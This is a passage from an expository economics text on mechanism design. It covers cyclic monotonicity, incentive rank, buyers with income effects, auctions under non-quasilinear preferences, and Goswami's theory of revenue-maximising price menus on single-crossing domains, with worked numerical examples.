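When outcomes differ in more than the chance of getting one object, a rising allocation no longer guarantees that suitable payments exist. Suppose there are three types of buyer and three products, with these valuations:

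| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Type 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

A designer wants type 1 to get product 1, type 2 to get product 2 and type 3 to get product 3. Product 2 must cost at least 1 more than product 1, or type 1 would choose product 2. For the same reason, product 3 must cost at least 1 more than product 2, and product 1 at least 1 more than product 3. No prices satisfy all three conditions, although suitable prices exist for any two types and their products.

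Jean-Charles Rochet found the general condition in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Let v(θ, x) be the value of outcome x to type θ, and take any cycle of types θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_J that returns to θ₀. If $x_j$ is the outcome intended for $\theta_j$, *cyclic monotonicity* requires

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}\big[v(\theta_j,x_{j+1})-v(\theta_{j+1},x_{j+1})\big]\le 0,$$

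where J + 1 stands for 0. Each term is the amount by which type $\theta_j$ would be better off than type $\theta_{j+1}$ if both had the outcome and payment intended for $\theta_{j+1}$. When nobody gains by lying, the term can't exceed the difference between their truthful payoffs, and these differences cancel around the cycle. In the example each term is 1, so the sum is 3 and the condition fails. Rochet proved that payments exist whenever the condition holds for all cycles.

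Saks and Yu proved in 2005 that, with finitely many outcomes, checking pairs of types is enough if every weighted average of two possible lists of valuations is also possible. Their theorem doesn't apply to the example because the example has only three types.

Rochet's sum adds different people's utility differences, which requires a common unit. Under quasilinearity, that unit is money. If how much Ann prefers one product to another depended on what she had already paid, there would be no single difference to put into the sum.

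### Incentive rank

For some quasilinear problems, a designer loses nothing by requiring a mechanism to be strategy-proof and not just Bayesian incentive compatible. Gershkov and colleagues showed in 2013 that if each person's type is a single number and her valuation is linear in it, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a strategy-proof counterpart that gives every type the same average utility and produces the same average total value. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer 2026) keeps utility linear in money but lets people value the prizes in any way, and works out exactly which valuations guarantee such a counterpart.

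Suppose three types value prizes A, B and C at (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6). Going from A to B is worth 1 more to the second type than to the first, and going from A to C is worth 2 more. For the third type, the corresponding figures are 2 and 4. The rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) are proportional, so the matrix they form has rank one. Whitmeyer calls this number the *incentive rank*. It is at most one exactly when utility has the form

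$$u(t,x)=M(t)f(x)+m(t)+g(x),$$

where t is the type and x the prize. Types then differ in how they trade off prizes only through the number M(t), which multiplies a score f(x) that is the same for everyone.

If the third type values C at 5 instead of 6, the rows become (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the rank rises to two. All three types still prefer C to B and B to A, so rankings of the prizes can't distinguish the two cases.

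Whitmeyer proves that the strategy-proof counterpart exists in every setting if and only if the incentive rank is at most one. The settings may have any number of participants, any alternatives that give them lotteries over the prizes, and any independent beliefs that give every type positive probability. In the basic counterexample for rank two, two people choose among three alternatives, and each person is equally likely to have any of three types. A Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism produces an average total value of 2/3, but any strategy-proof mechanism that gives each type the same average utility as this one does produces at most 5/9.

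The rank can't exceed one if there are only two types or two prizes. With at least three of each, rank one requires exact proportionality, so almost all valuations have a higher rank. The formula θq has rank one, so the equivalence for a single object doesn't carry over to most problems with several prizes, even when utility is linear in money.

### Buyers with income effects

Quasilinearity is a reasonable approximation when payments are small. In *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions*, Malik and Mishra (2020) doubt that it fits radio spectrum auctions, where bidders often borrow at substantial interest rates. A company that pays more for a licence also has less left to invest in the network that makes the licence valuable.

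Kazumura and colleagues replace quasilinearity with four conditions, and call preferences that satisfy them *classical*:

- Paying less for the same alternative is better.
- If everyone agrees that one alternative is better than another, such as two units of a good and one unit, a person prefers it at equal payments.
- Preferences are continuous.
- Some change in payment can make up for any change of alternative.

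These conditions guarantee that for any bundle z and any alternative a, exactly one payment makes the person indifferent between z and getting a at that payment. Kazumura and colleagues call this payment her valuation of a at z. The difference between this valuation and the payment in z generally depends on the payment in z, but under quasilinearity it doesn't.

One of their examples has the utility function

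$$u(a,p)=w\,a\,e^{-\theta p}-p,$$

where a is 1 if the person gets the object and 0 if not, p is her payment, and w and θ are positive numbers that describe her. Take w = θ = 1. Not buying and paying nothing gives utility 0, so the equivalent price for the object solves e^(−p) = p, which gives about 0.567. If she has already paid 1, her utility without the object is −1. The equivalent total payment then solves e^(−p) − p = −1 and is about 1.278, so she would pay only 0.278 more.

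| Payment already made | Extra amount she would pay for the object |
|---|---|
| −1 (she has received 1) | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.567 |
| 1 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.120 |

This is a *positive income effect*: the richer she is, the more she will pay.

The theorems also require the domain to be rich enough. A domain satisfies *one-point richness* if every list of payments that respects the agreed order of the alternatives is an indifference vector of someone in the domain. Quasilinear preferences satisfy this. The stronger condition, *two-point richness*, requires that for any two such lists, the second with higher payments and slightly smaller gaps between the alternatives, someone in the domain has both as indifference vectors. Quasilinear preferences fail this condition because all the indifference vectors of a quasilinear preference have the same gaps. But a domain can satisfy it even when everyone's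 preference is arbitrarily close to quasilinear. The two-parameter family above also satisfies it, because one can choose w and θ to match any two such vectors.

#### Posted prices and monotonicity

In a strategy-proof mechanism for one person, every report that leads to the same alternative must lead to the same price. Otherwise, a person whose true report led to a higher price could misreport and get the same alternative for less. Kazumura and colleagues call this the *posted-price property*.

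A second condition follows from comparing two people. Suppose Bob gets the bundle z, and Ann gets alternative a at price p. Bob must not prefer Ann's bundle, so p is at least his valuation of a at z. Ann must not prefer z, so p is at most her valuation of a at z. Ann's valuation of a at z is therefore at least as high as Bob's. Kazumura and colleagues call a mechanism *monotone* if this holds for all such pairs. They prove that on a domain with two-point richness, a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone and has posted prices. (When the alternatives have no complete agreed order, this theorem needs a somewhat stronger version of richness.)

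For quasilinear buyers, monotonicity and a posted price aren't enough to ensure truthful reporting. Suppose a seller gives the object to everyone who reports a value above 0.5 but charges 0.7. This mechanism meets both conditions, but a buyer who values the object at 0.6 would rather lie and get nothing.

In a richer domain, monotonicity rules out this mechanism. Suppose Ann would pay 0.51 for the object if she has paid nothing, and Bob would pay 0.49. Ann gets the object and Bob doesn't. Ann is indifferent between getting the object for 0.7 and paying 0.25 without getting it, a difference of 0.45. Bob's willingness to pay falls more slowly as he pays more, so he is indifferent between getting the object for 0.7 and paying 0.22 without getting it, a difference of 0.48. Starting from the object at a price of 0.7, Bob values it more than Ann does, so the mechanism isn't monotone. If the price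 were 0.5, this reversal could not occur, because everyone above the cutoff would prefer to buy and everyone below it would not.

#### Only one payment rule

Adding 1 to every payment, including the payment for getting nothing, doesn't change what quasilinear buyers choose. It does change the choice of the buyer with w = θ = 1. She buys the object if it costs 0.5 and not buying is free, but she doesn't buy it if it costs 1.5 and not buying costs 1, because she would then pay at most 0.278 extra for it.

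Kazumura and colleagues prove that on domains with two-point richness, any change in prices alters someone's choice. At most one payment rule makes a given allocation rule strategy-proof, so the free constant in the revenue equivalence formula disappears.

*Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) studies buyers who have ordinary valuations but can't pay more than a private budget. With such budgets, two payment rules for the same allocation may differ by several constants, one for each minimum budget that an outcome requires. The theorems of Kazumura and colleagues don't apply to these buyers, because no affordable payment makes up for exceeding the budget.

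#### Zero payment for the worst alternative

A seller who lets people refuse to take part can't charge them for getting nothing, but could pay them. With quasilinear buyers, such payments never raise revenue, because the seller can raise every price by the same amount, until getting nothing costs zero, without changing what anyone buys. With income effects, raising every price equally could change who buys what.

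Kazumura and colleagues show that, on any domain, it is still unnecessary to pay people who get nothing. They start from a strategy-proof mechanism that people join voluntarily and set the payment for getting nothing to zero. Then they go through the other alternatives from cheapest to most expensive. They raise each price as far as they can without making anyone who used to choose that alternative prefer one they have already repriced. When people choose again at the new prices, some may switch, but only to an alternative that originally cost at least as much as their old one, so nobody pays less than before.

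A seller of a single object who doesn't use lotteries therefore only chooses one price. Let G(κ) be the share of buyers who, having paid nothing so far, would pay at most κ for the object. The seller maximises κ(1 − G(κ)), and under a standard condition on G the best price solves κ = (1 − G(κ))/g(κ), where g is the density. If G is uniform between 0 and 1, the price is 1/2 and the revenue is 1/4, the same as with quasilinear buyers. Each buyer only compares getting the object at the posted price with getting nothing and paying nothing, so her other indifference vectors don't matter.

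### Cycles without a common unit

*(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) gives a version of cyclic monotonicity that works without quasilinearity. This version replaces Rochet's sum with a chain of indifferences. The three products above can illustrate it, although the valuations there are quasilinear.

If type 1 gets product 1 for free, type 3 must receive a payment of at least 1 with product 3, because she values product 1 at 3 and product 3 at only 2. Type 2 values product 3 at 3, so type 3's bundle is worth at least 4 to her. She values product 2 at 2, so she must receive a payment of at least 2 with it. Type 2's bundle is then worth at least 5 to type 1, whose own bundle is worth only 2, so no payments work.

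Each step requires only a payment that makes a person indifferent between two bundles, and such a payment exists for any classical preference. Tian and Hu prove that payments implementing an allocation exist if and only if, for some starting type and starting payment, no chain leads to a bundle that the starting type strictly prefers. They use the theorem to show, without assuming that utility is smooth, that a seller can implement any rising allocation when buyers' preferences are single-crossing.

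With quasilinear preferences, the starting payment doesn't matter, because raising it by 1 raises every other payment in the chain by 1. With income effects, an allocation rule may be implementable for one starting payment but not for another. Tian and Hu call an allocation rule *strongly implementable* if the designer can fix any one type's payment at any level and still find payments for the others. No allocation rule is strongly implementable on the rich domains of Kazumura and colleagues, because each has at most one payment rule there.

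### Auctions for several objects

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism uses people's valuations both to find the outcome with the highest total valuation and to set the charges. If these valuations depend on payments, the designer must choose which valuations to use. A natural choice is what each person would be willing to pay if she had paid nothing yet, but the mechanism may then no longer be strategy-proof.

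Suppose Ann wants one of two houses and is indifferent between buying house A for 10, buying house B for 6 and buying nothing. Bob wants only A and would pay 7, and Carol wants only B and would pay 2.5. The highest total value is 13, with B for Ann and A for Bob, so Ann gets B and pays 2.5, the value that Carol loses. But when Ann pays less, she feels richer and cares more about getting the better house. Suppose she is indifferent between A for 7 and B for 2, so she prefers A for 7 to B for 2.5. If she claims that A is worth 11 to her, the highest total becomes 13.5, with A for Ann and B for Carol, and she gets A for 7.

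Another mechanism avoids this problem when everyone wants at most one object. It charges the lowest *Walrasian equilibrium prices*, which are prices at which each person can have her favourite option and any unsold object is free. In the example, the lowest such prices are 7 for A and 2 for B, and Ann takes A while Carol takes B. If A cost less, Bob would want it too, and if B cost less, Ann would switch to it. Demange and Gale showed in 1985 that this mechanism is strategy-proof for all classical preferences.

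In *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026) prove that, on the domain of all classical preferences, this mechanism is the only one that is strategy-proof, leaves nobody worse off for taking part, gives nobody a subsidy, assigns every object to someone, and makes any two people with identical preferences equally well off. The theorem assumes at least two different objects and more people than objects. The mechanism is also efficient, although none of the five properties directly requires efficiency.

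If the designer knows that preferences are quasilinear, or that everyone has positive income effects, many other mechanisms also have the five properties. As with voting, more mechanisms have the desired properties when the domain of preferences is narrower.

Bidders who need several objects at once cause further difficulties. Malik and Mishra study bidders with *dichotomous* preferences, who would pay the same for any bundle of objects they find acceptable and nothing for the rest. In their example, bidder 1 would pay 3.9 for two objects together and nothing for one. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one object and would pay 2 for it if they have paid nothing, or 2 + 3t after a payment of t. They therefore have negative income effects, meaning that they would pay less if they were richer.

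The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism gives bidders 2 and 3 one object each and charges each of them 1.9, for a total of 3.8. But each would be just as happy to receive 0.025 and no object, because after receiving 0.025 they would pay at most 1.925 for an object, a net payment of 1.9. The seller could pay each of them 0.025, sell both objects to bidder 1 for 3.9, and keep 3.85. This would make the seller better off and nobody worse off, so the original outcome was inefficient. With quasilinear preferences, bidders 2 and 3 would each have needed 0.1 to be as happy without an object, and the seller would have kept only 3.7.

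Malik and Mishra prove that with at least three bidders and two objects, no mechanism on the domain of all dichotomous preferences is strategy-proof, efficient, voluntary and free of subsidies. If the domain excludes negative income effects, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism has all four properties. Winners then want more money to give up an object than they would have paid to get it, so no profitable resale is possible. But the four properties become incompatible again if the domain includes all quasilinear dichotomous preferences and even one reasonable preference that has positive income effects but isn't dichotomous.

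### Group decisions with payments

With payments, a group can get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is strategy-proof and has no dictator. Ma and colleagues show that this depends on parallel indifference curves. In their setting, a group chooses one of three or more alternatives for everyone and may charge its members. The mechanism must be strategy-proof, be able to select every alternative, use no lotteries and pay no subsidies. It must also leave each member at least as well off as she would be with her least favourite alternative and no payment.

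Suppose the domain contains all quasilinear preferences and just one other preference, whose indifference curves aren't parallel over the relevant range of payments. Then only a *fixed-price dictatorship* meets these requirements, in which one person chooses her favourite alternative from a list of fixed prices and the others have no influence. With only two alternatives, every preference counts as parallel in that range, so the result doesn't apply.

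Income effects can also remove an impossibility. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller with private, quasilinear valuations of an object. They showed that, in general, a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can make the two trade exactly when trade is efficient only if it forces someone to take part or brings in outside money. According to Kazumura and colleagues, Garratt and Pycia found that this impossibility disappears for most preferences that aren't quasilinear, in a model that allows lotteries.

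## Can a seller find the best menu of prices from indifference curves alone?

Myerson's method for finding the most profitable way to sell an object assumes that utility is linear in money. In two 2024 papers, Goswami looks for the best menu without assuming any formula for utility. As before, a buyer faces bundles (t, q) of a payment and a chance of getting an object. Her preference is continuous, and she always prefers lower payments and higher chances. The seller knows only how likely each part of the domain is. It is easiest to think of each possible preference as a different buyer.

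Goswami assumes that the domain is single-crossing, so the indifference curves of two different buyers meet at most once. The domain must also be *rich*, which means that whenever one bundle has both a higher payment and a higher chance than another, some buyer in the domain finds the two equally good.

### Ordering the buyers without a parameter

Suppose a buyer, Ann, finds bundle a and a larger bundle b equally good. No other buyer does, because another indifference curve through both bundles would meet Ann's twice. Every other buyer therefore strictly prefers one of the two, and we can rank them above Ann if they prefer b and below her if they prefer a.

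This is useful only because every pair of bundles gives the same order, which Goswami shows using a result from a 2015 paper on exchange economies. A buyer who would pay more than Ann for some extra chance would pay more than Ann for any extra chance, whatever bundle they both start from.

One can also label the buyers with numbers, using a small quarter circle around the bundle (0, 0), where the buyer pays nothing and gets nothing. Each buyer's indifference curve through (0, 0) crosses this arc once. Single-crossing ensures that no two buyers' curves cross it at the same point, and richness ensures that every point on it between the axes lies on some buyer's curve. The buyers therefore correspond, in order, to the points of an interval. The labels aren't valuations, since the numbers between 7 and 8 would work as well as those between 0 and 1.

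This is a strong assumption about people, because it means a seller can work out a buyer's entire ranking from just one pair of bundles, one larger than the other, that she finds equally good.

#### One order, two parameters

Although the buyers form a line, a formula for their utility may contain more than one parameter. Goswami's example combines two families:

$$\theta\sqrt{q}-t^2\;\;(0<\theta\le 2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sqrt{q}-\alpha t^2\;\;(0<\alpha\le 1).$$

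In the first family, buyers differ in how much they value a chance of getting the object. In the second, they all value it highly but differ in how much they mind paying. The families share the buyer with θ = 2 and α = 1, and together they form a rich single-crossing domain. Goswami concludes that describing this domain takes two parameters.

That is true of the formulas as written, but not of the preferences. Dividing 2√q − αt² by α gives (2/α)√q − t² and doesn't change the ranking, so a buyer with α = 1/2 has the same ranking as one with utility 4√q − t². The combined domain is therefore θ√q − t² for all positive θ. Saying that a buyer values the object more or that he minds paying less describes the same indifference curves, and the seller has no reason to distinguish the two.

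#### A preference made of two pieces

Goswami also builds a preference by joining two families of curves at a cutoff probability. The first family is q^δ − t, with δ between 1/4 and 1/3. It isn't single-crossing, because the curves for δ = 1/4 and δ = 1/3 can touch at a chance of about 3%. At high enough chances, buyers with a higher δ will always pay more for an extra chance of winning. Goswami therefore keeps these curves above a cutoff, such as 10%, and below it uses the straight lines of gq − t, where g rises with δ from 1/8 to 1/2. The resulting domain is single-crossing. One interpretation is that a good chance of winning makes the buyer enthusiastic about taking part.

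For the highest buyer, with δ = 1/3 and g = 1/2, an extra percentage point is worth 0.005 just below the cutoff and about 0.015 just above it, so her indifference curves have a kink. Goswami says that her utility function can't be written in terms of q^{1/3} − t and q/2 − t. But one only needs to shift one piece so that the two meet at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, her utility is v(q) − t, where

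$$v(q)=\begin{cases} q/2 & \text{if } q\le 0.1,\\ q^{1/3}-0.414 & \text{if } q>0.1.\end{cases}$$

She would pay up to 0.586 to get the object for certain. Goswami's arguments don't need this formula, since they use only the curves.

### What truthful reporting requires

Goswami proves that every strategy-proof mechanism on a rich single-crossing domain has two properties. It is *monotone*, meaning that a higher buyer gets the same bundle as a lower one or a larger one. It also has a *continuous indirect preference correspondence*, which assigns each buyer the indifference curve through her bundle and replaces the payoff function U(θ) in Myerson's analysis. Continuity means that when a sequence of buyers converges to a given buyer from one side, their bundles converge to one that she finds exactly as good as her own.

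Monotonicity can be proved by contradiction. If two buyers get different bundles, one bundle must be larger, since otherwise one would be at least as good in both respects and both buyers would ask for it. If the lower buyer got the larger bundle, she would find it at least as good as the smaller one, so the higher buyer would strictly prefer it and would misreport to get it.

To show continuity, suppose a buyer preferred the limit of her neighbours' bundles to her own. She would then imitate a close enough neighbour. If she preferred her own bundle to the limit, her close neighbours would too, and they would imitate her. A mechanism can therefore jump from one bundle to another only at a buyer who is indifferent between them.

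Neither monotonicity nor indifference at the jumps is enough alone. The mechanism that gave the object to everyone with a valuation above 0.5 but charged 0.7 was monotone, but the buyer at the jump was not indifferent. Now suppose a seller charges 2 for the object to buyers with valuations above 2, charges 1 to those with valuations below 1, and sells nothing to those in between. The buyers at both jumps are indifferent, but the mechanism isn't monotone, and the buyers below 1 pay more than the object is worth to them.

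#### Three bundles and two boundary buyers

When the menu is finite, monotonicity and continuity together guarantee strategy-proofness. Suppose the menu contains the bundles a, b and c, from smallest to largest. By monotonicity, the lowest buyers get a, those in the middle get b and the highest get c. By continuity, the buyer $R_1$ on the boundary between a and b is indifferent between those two bundles, and the buyer $R_2$ on the boundary between b and c is indifferent between b and c.

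These two indifferences settle everyone else's choice:

- Buyers between $R_1$ and $R_2$ prefer b to a because they are above $R_1$, and b to c because they are below $R_2$.
- Buyers below $R_1$ prefer a to b. They are also below $R_2$, so they prefer b to c, and by transitivity a to c.
- Buyers above $R_2$ prefer c to b, and since they are also above $R_1$, they prefer b to a.

Everyone therefore gets her favourite bundle. The same reasoning works for any finite number of bundles. A menu of ten bundles, for example, has only nine boundaries to check.

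The seller can also start with the bundles, and single-crossing then determines the boundary buyers. If these buyers are in the wrong order, nobody chooses the middle bundle. For example, suppose buyers have utility θq − t² and can buy nothing, pay 0.5 for a half chance of getting the object, or pay 0.6 for the object. The buyer who is indifferent between buying nothing and the half chance has θ = 0.5, and the one who is indifferent between the half chance and the object has θ = 0.22. Everyone above 0.22 prefers the object to the half chance, and everyone else prefers buying nothing to the half chance.

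#### An infinite menu that fails

The converse breaks down when the menu is a continuous line of bundles. In Goswami's counterexample, buyers have utility θq − t with θ between 1 and 2, and the mechanism is

$$F(\theta)=\left(\frac{\theta-1}{3},\;\theta-1\right).$$

A higher θ brings a higher payment and a higher chance, and the bundles change smoothly, so both properties hold. No buyer is worse off than if she bought nothing. But an extra 30 percentage points of chance costs only 0.1, and every buyer values it at 0.3 or more, so everyone wants the last bundle, which gives the object for certain at a price of 1/3. A buyer with θ = 1.5 has a payoff of about 0.58 if she tells the truth and about 1.17 if she claims θ = 2.

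With a finite menu, the chance can rise only in jumps, and continuity forces a buyer to be indifferent at every jump. This mechanism has no jumps, so continuity doesn't limit how fast the payment rises along the menu. For linear utility, Myerson's formula adds the missing condition that the payoff must rise at the rate q. At θ = 1.5, the payoff in this mechanism rises at a rate of about 1.67 instead of 0.5.

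In *Strategy-proof Selling*, Goswami extends the converse to infinite menus whose bundles one can list, provided that the menu has only finitely many limit points and includes them all. A menu that offers the object with chances of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and also for certain, meets these conditions if the payments converge to the price of getting the object for certain.

### The revenue programme

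Boundary buyers make it easy to calculate revenue. Let the menu consist of $z_0=(0,0)$ and n larger bundles $z_k=(t_k,q_k)$, and let $R_k$ be the buyer who is indifferent between $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$. If μ gives the probability of each interval of buyers, the seller's problem is to choose the bundles and boundary buyers that maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k\,\mu\big([R_k,R_{k+1}]\big),$$

where $R_{n+1}$ is the highest buyer in the domain. The constraints are the n indifferences and the requirement that the payments, the chances and the boundary buyers all come in increasing order. Because (0, 0) is on the menu, nobody loses by taking part.

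Goswami proves that this problem has a solution for every maximum number of bundles. The proof assumes that the buyers form a closed interval with a lowest and a highest member, that every smaller interval has positive probability, and that no single buyer does. Payments can't exceed what the highest buyer would pay for the object, so any sequence of menus whose revenue approaches the least upper bound has a subsequence that converges, along with its boundary buyers. Those buyers are still indifferent in the limit, and revenue changes continuously because each single buyer has zero probability. The limiting menu therefore earns the highest possible revenue.

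Revenue could keep rising as the menu gets longer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any finite menu is the best of all. Goswami's *Approximate Revenue from Finite Range Mechanisms* (2024) shows that finite menus can get arbitrarily close to the revenue of any strategy-proof mechanism that people join voluntarily. A seller can therefore lengthen the menu until the gains become negligible.

Regrouping the sum shows what the seller needs to know. Everyone who takes $z_k$ or a larger bundle pays the surcharge $t_k-t_{k-1}$, so average revenue is

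$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(t_k-t_{k-1})\times\big(\text{share of buyers who prefer } z_k \text{ to } z_{k-1}\big).$$

These shares describe how customers rank bundles, so a seller could in principle estimate them by offering different groups of customers a choice between two bundles, without writing down a utility function.

### When a lottery ticket raises revenue

Suppose buyers have utility θq − t² and θ is uniform on (0, 1]. A buyer pays t whether or not she wins, and each further unit of payment hurts her more than the last. If the seller's only offer is the object at price t, everyone with θ above t² buys it. Revenue is t(1 − t²), which reaches its maximum of about 0.385 at a price of about 0.577.

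A menu that offers a half chance of getting the object for 0.346 and the object itself for 0.592 brings in more revenue. A buyer who is indifferent between buying nothing and taking the half chance has θ = 0.346²/0.5, or about 0.24. For a buyer who is indifferent between the half chance and the object, θ − 0.592² = θ/2 − 0.346², so her θ is about 0.46. About 22% of buyers take the half chance and 54% take the object, so revenue is about 0.396.

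The seller can do slightly better still by making the cheap option a 20% chance. The table lists the best menus with one, two and three paid bundles, as well as the menu with the half chance:

| Menu of (payment, chance) | Cutoffs for θ | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| (0.577, 1) | 0.33 | 0.385 |
| (0.346, 0.5), (0.592, 1) | 0.24, 0.46 | 0.396 |
| (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 1) | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.400 |
| (0.101, 0.07), (0.303, 0.36), (0.606, 1) | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.404 |

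Lottery tickets help because these buyers will pay a lot for a small chance of getting the object. A buyer with θ = 0.2 would pay up to 0.447 for the object and up to 0.2 for a 20% chance of it. A buyer with linear utility who values the object equally would pay only up to 0.089 for that chance.

#### Why linear buyers get a single price

With utility θq − t, the surcharge at each step is $\theta_k(q_k-q_{k-1})$, where $\theta_k$ is the boundary buyer's valuation. If Γ(θ) is the share of buyers with valuations up to θ, revenue is

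$$\sum_{k}(q_k-q_{k-1})\;\theta_k\big(1-\Gamma(\theta_k)\big).$$

The seller would earn $\theta_k(1-\Gamma(\theta_k))$ by offering only the object at price $\theta_k$. The weights $q_k-q_{k-1}$ add up to at most 1, so no menu can earn more than the best single price.

Goswami derives this result from the *hazard rate*, the density of buyers at θ divided by the share of buyers above θ. At an optimum, the hazard rate at each boundary must equal the extra chance per unit of extra payment at that boundary, which is 1/θ for linear buyers. If the hazard rate rises with θ, it can equal the falling function 1/θ only once, so the menu has just one boundary. Goswami adds that a single price is optimal even if the hazard rate doesn't rise with θ, which agrees with the weighted sum.

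If linear buyers valued the object as the quadratic buyers do, at √θ, their valuations would have a rising hazard rate, and 0.385 would be the most any menu could earn from them. Both kinds of buyer would buy the object in the same numbers at every price. The seller could not tell from these sales alone which kind he faces, because the two differ only in what they would pay for a less than certain chance of getting the object.

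Goswami also considers utility θq − t², with θ uniform between 1 and 2. The best menu is then a single price of 1, at which everyone buys. Goswami describes the argument for this as a general method for checking whether a single price is optimal. The conclusion is correct, but the argument doesn't carry over to other distributions, because it varies the price and the chance of the intermediate bundle separately, while the upper boundary buyer's indifference ties them together. When θ is uniform on (0, 1], the same argument would rule out offering the 20% chance, even though offering it raises revenue from 0.385 to 0.400.

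### Comparison with smooth utility

Economists used single-crossing long before these papers. Goswami traces its use in the theory of contracts to James Mirrlees's work in 1971, Michael Spence's in 1973 and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's in 1976. The usual version, often called the Spence–Mirrlees condition, starts from a differentiable utility function u(t, q; θ) and requires that

$$-\frac{\partial u/\partial q}{\partial u/\partial t}$$

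rise with θ. This ratio is the amount a buyer would pay per unit for a small extra chance. For θq − t² it is θ/(2t). In 1984 Roger Guesnerie and Jean-Jacques Laffont used a differentiable condition of this kind, with a single parameter θ, to study which allocation rules a designer can implement when the rules are smooth except at isolated points.

The ratio is already ordinal, because a smooth increasing transformation of u multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Goswami therefore has no information about intensity to remove from the older theory. The new version instead removes the need for smooth curves and for a parameter that orders the buyers in advance. For example, it covers the buyer with the kink at 10%, to whom the derivative condition doesn't apply at the cutoff. Goswami doesn't present the older results as special cases of the new ones, since Guesnerie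 and Laffont asked a different question.

Smoothness is useful when one has it. Goswami points out that substituting a payment formula into revenue, as Myerson did, becomes awkward with θq − t², because the payment is then the square root of an expression that contains an integral. But in the example with θ uniform on (0, 1], calculus still gives the best menu of any length. As θ rises slightly, truthful reporting requires the squared payment to rise by θ times the rise in the chance. Maximising average payment under this condition leads to

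$$q(\theta)=8\theta^3,\qquad t(\theta)=\sqrt{6}\,\theta^2\qquad\text{for }\theta\le\tfrac12,$$

and everyone with a higher θ gets the object for about 0.612. Average revenue is 1/√6, or about 0.408. No finite menu reaches this amount, but the one with three paid bundles earns 99% of it and a single price earns 94%.

### Extensions and their limits

A formula such as θq − t makes little sense if q stands for quality and the seller can only say which version of a product is better. The theorem about finite menus still applies, since it only requires the versions to be in order. Guaranteeing that a best menu exists is harder when the versions are fixed. If a regulator requires the seller to offer every version, and each must cost strictly more than the one below it, revenue may keep rising as two prices get closer together. In that case there is no best menu, because the two prices can never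 be equal.

The basic model also leaves out buyers who pay only if they win. With no chance of winning, such a buyer doesn't care what price she would have paid, so lower payments aren't always better for her. In *Strategy-proof Selling*, Goswami includes these buyers by requiring single-crossing only for bundles that both buyers being compared strictly prefer to nothing. Each buyer then has a highest acceptable price, and these prices determine the order. The characterisation of finite menus still holds if buyers who gain nothing from the mechanism get the bundle (0, 0). This version covers some risk-averse buyers, but Goswami only sets out the revenue programme for them and doesn't solve it.

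#### Several buyers

A seller who solves the problem separately for each buyer can promise the same object to more than one of them. When θ is uniform between 1 and 2 and utility is θq − t², the best price for one buyer is 1 and everyone accepts it, so two buyers would both expect to get the object. Goswami avoids this with a condition called *lower-efficiency*, under which only the buyer with the highest preference can win. The seller then solves the single-buyer problem for each person, counting only preferences that lie above those of all her rivals. For linear buyers with the same distribution of valuations and a rising hazard rate, this gives Myerson's second-price auction with a minimum price.

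For other preferences, lower-efficiency can cost the seller a lot of revenue. Suppose a seller knows that two buyers have utility θq − t², with θ equal to 1 and 0.99. Selling to the buyer with the higher θ earns at most 1. Giving each buyer a half chance would earn about 0.707 from one and 0.704 from the other, or 1.41 in total, but that would violate lower-efficiency.

#### Buyers who don't form a line

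The most serious restriction is that all buyers must fit into one order. Goswami considers a market with two equally common groups. Buyers in one group have utility θ√q − t/2 and those in the other have θq^{1/3} − t/3, with θ uniform between 1 and 5 in both. Each group alone is single-crossing, but the two together are not. For example, a buyer with θ = 2 in the first group would pay 2.83 for a half chance of getting the object and another 1.17 to make it certain. A buyer with θ ≈ 1.78 in the second group would pay 4.24 and another 1.10. The second buyer would pay more for the half chance but less for the increase to certainty, so neither ranks above the other. Checking the boundaries between neighbouring bundles therefore no longer shows that a menu works.

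If the seller could tell the groups apart, he would charge 5 to the group with √q and 7.5 to the group with q^{1/3}, and earn about 3.91 on average. If he can't, everyone will claim to belong to the group that pays 5. The best single price is then 6, which earns 3.75. The programme can't be used to determine whether a longer menu would earn more, because it relies on the order.

#### Solving the programme

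Goswami's theorem proves that a best menu of each length exists, but even within a single-crossing domain it doesn't show how to find one. The unknowns include the boundary buyers, who are represented by preferences rather than numbers. Goswami hopes that methods for computing on abstract spaces will help, but solves the programme only for cases with a utility formula.

A seller could instead work with the shares of customers who prefer one bundle to another. With ten possible payments and ten possible chances of getting the object, there are 2,025 such shares, one for each pair in which one bundle has both the higher payment and the higher chance. Single-crossing links these shares, since the same order of buyers must explain all of them, but it doesn't let him calculate one share from another. A formula such as θq − t² does, once he knows the distribution of θ, which he could learn from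 sales of the object alone. If the formula is wrong, the menu he calculates may be wrong too. For example, a seller who mistook the quadratic buyers for linear ones would wrongly leave lottery tickets off the menu.

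## What changes when outcomes are lotteries?

Some rules use chance on purpose. A city may break ties between school applicants by lot, and a university may draw names to decide who chooses a room first. Each participant then faces a lottery but usually reports only her ranking of the definite outcomes. If Ann prefers a to b and b to c, we can infer that she prefers an even chance of a or b to an even chance of a or c. As before, we can't infer from her ranking whether she prefers b for certain to an even chance of a or c.

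### Stochastic dominance

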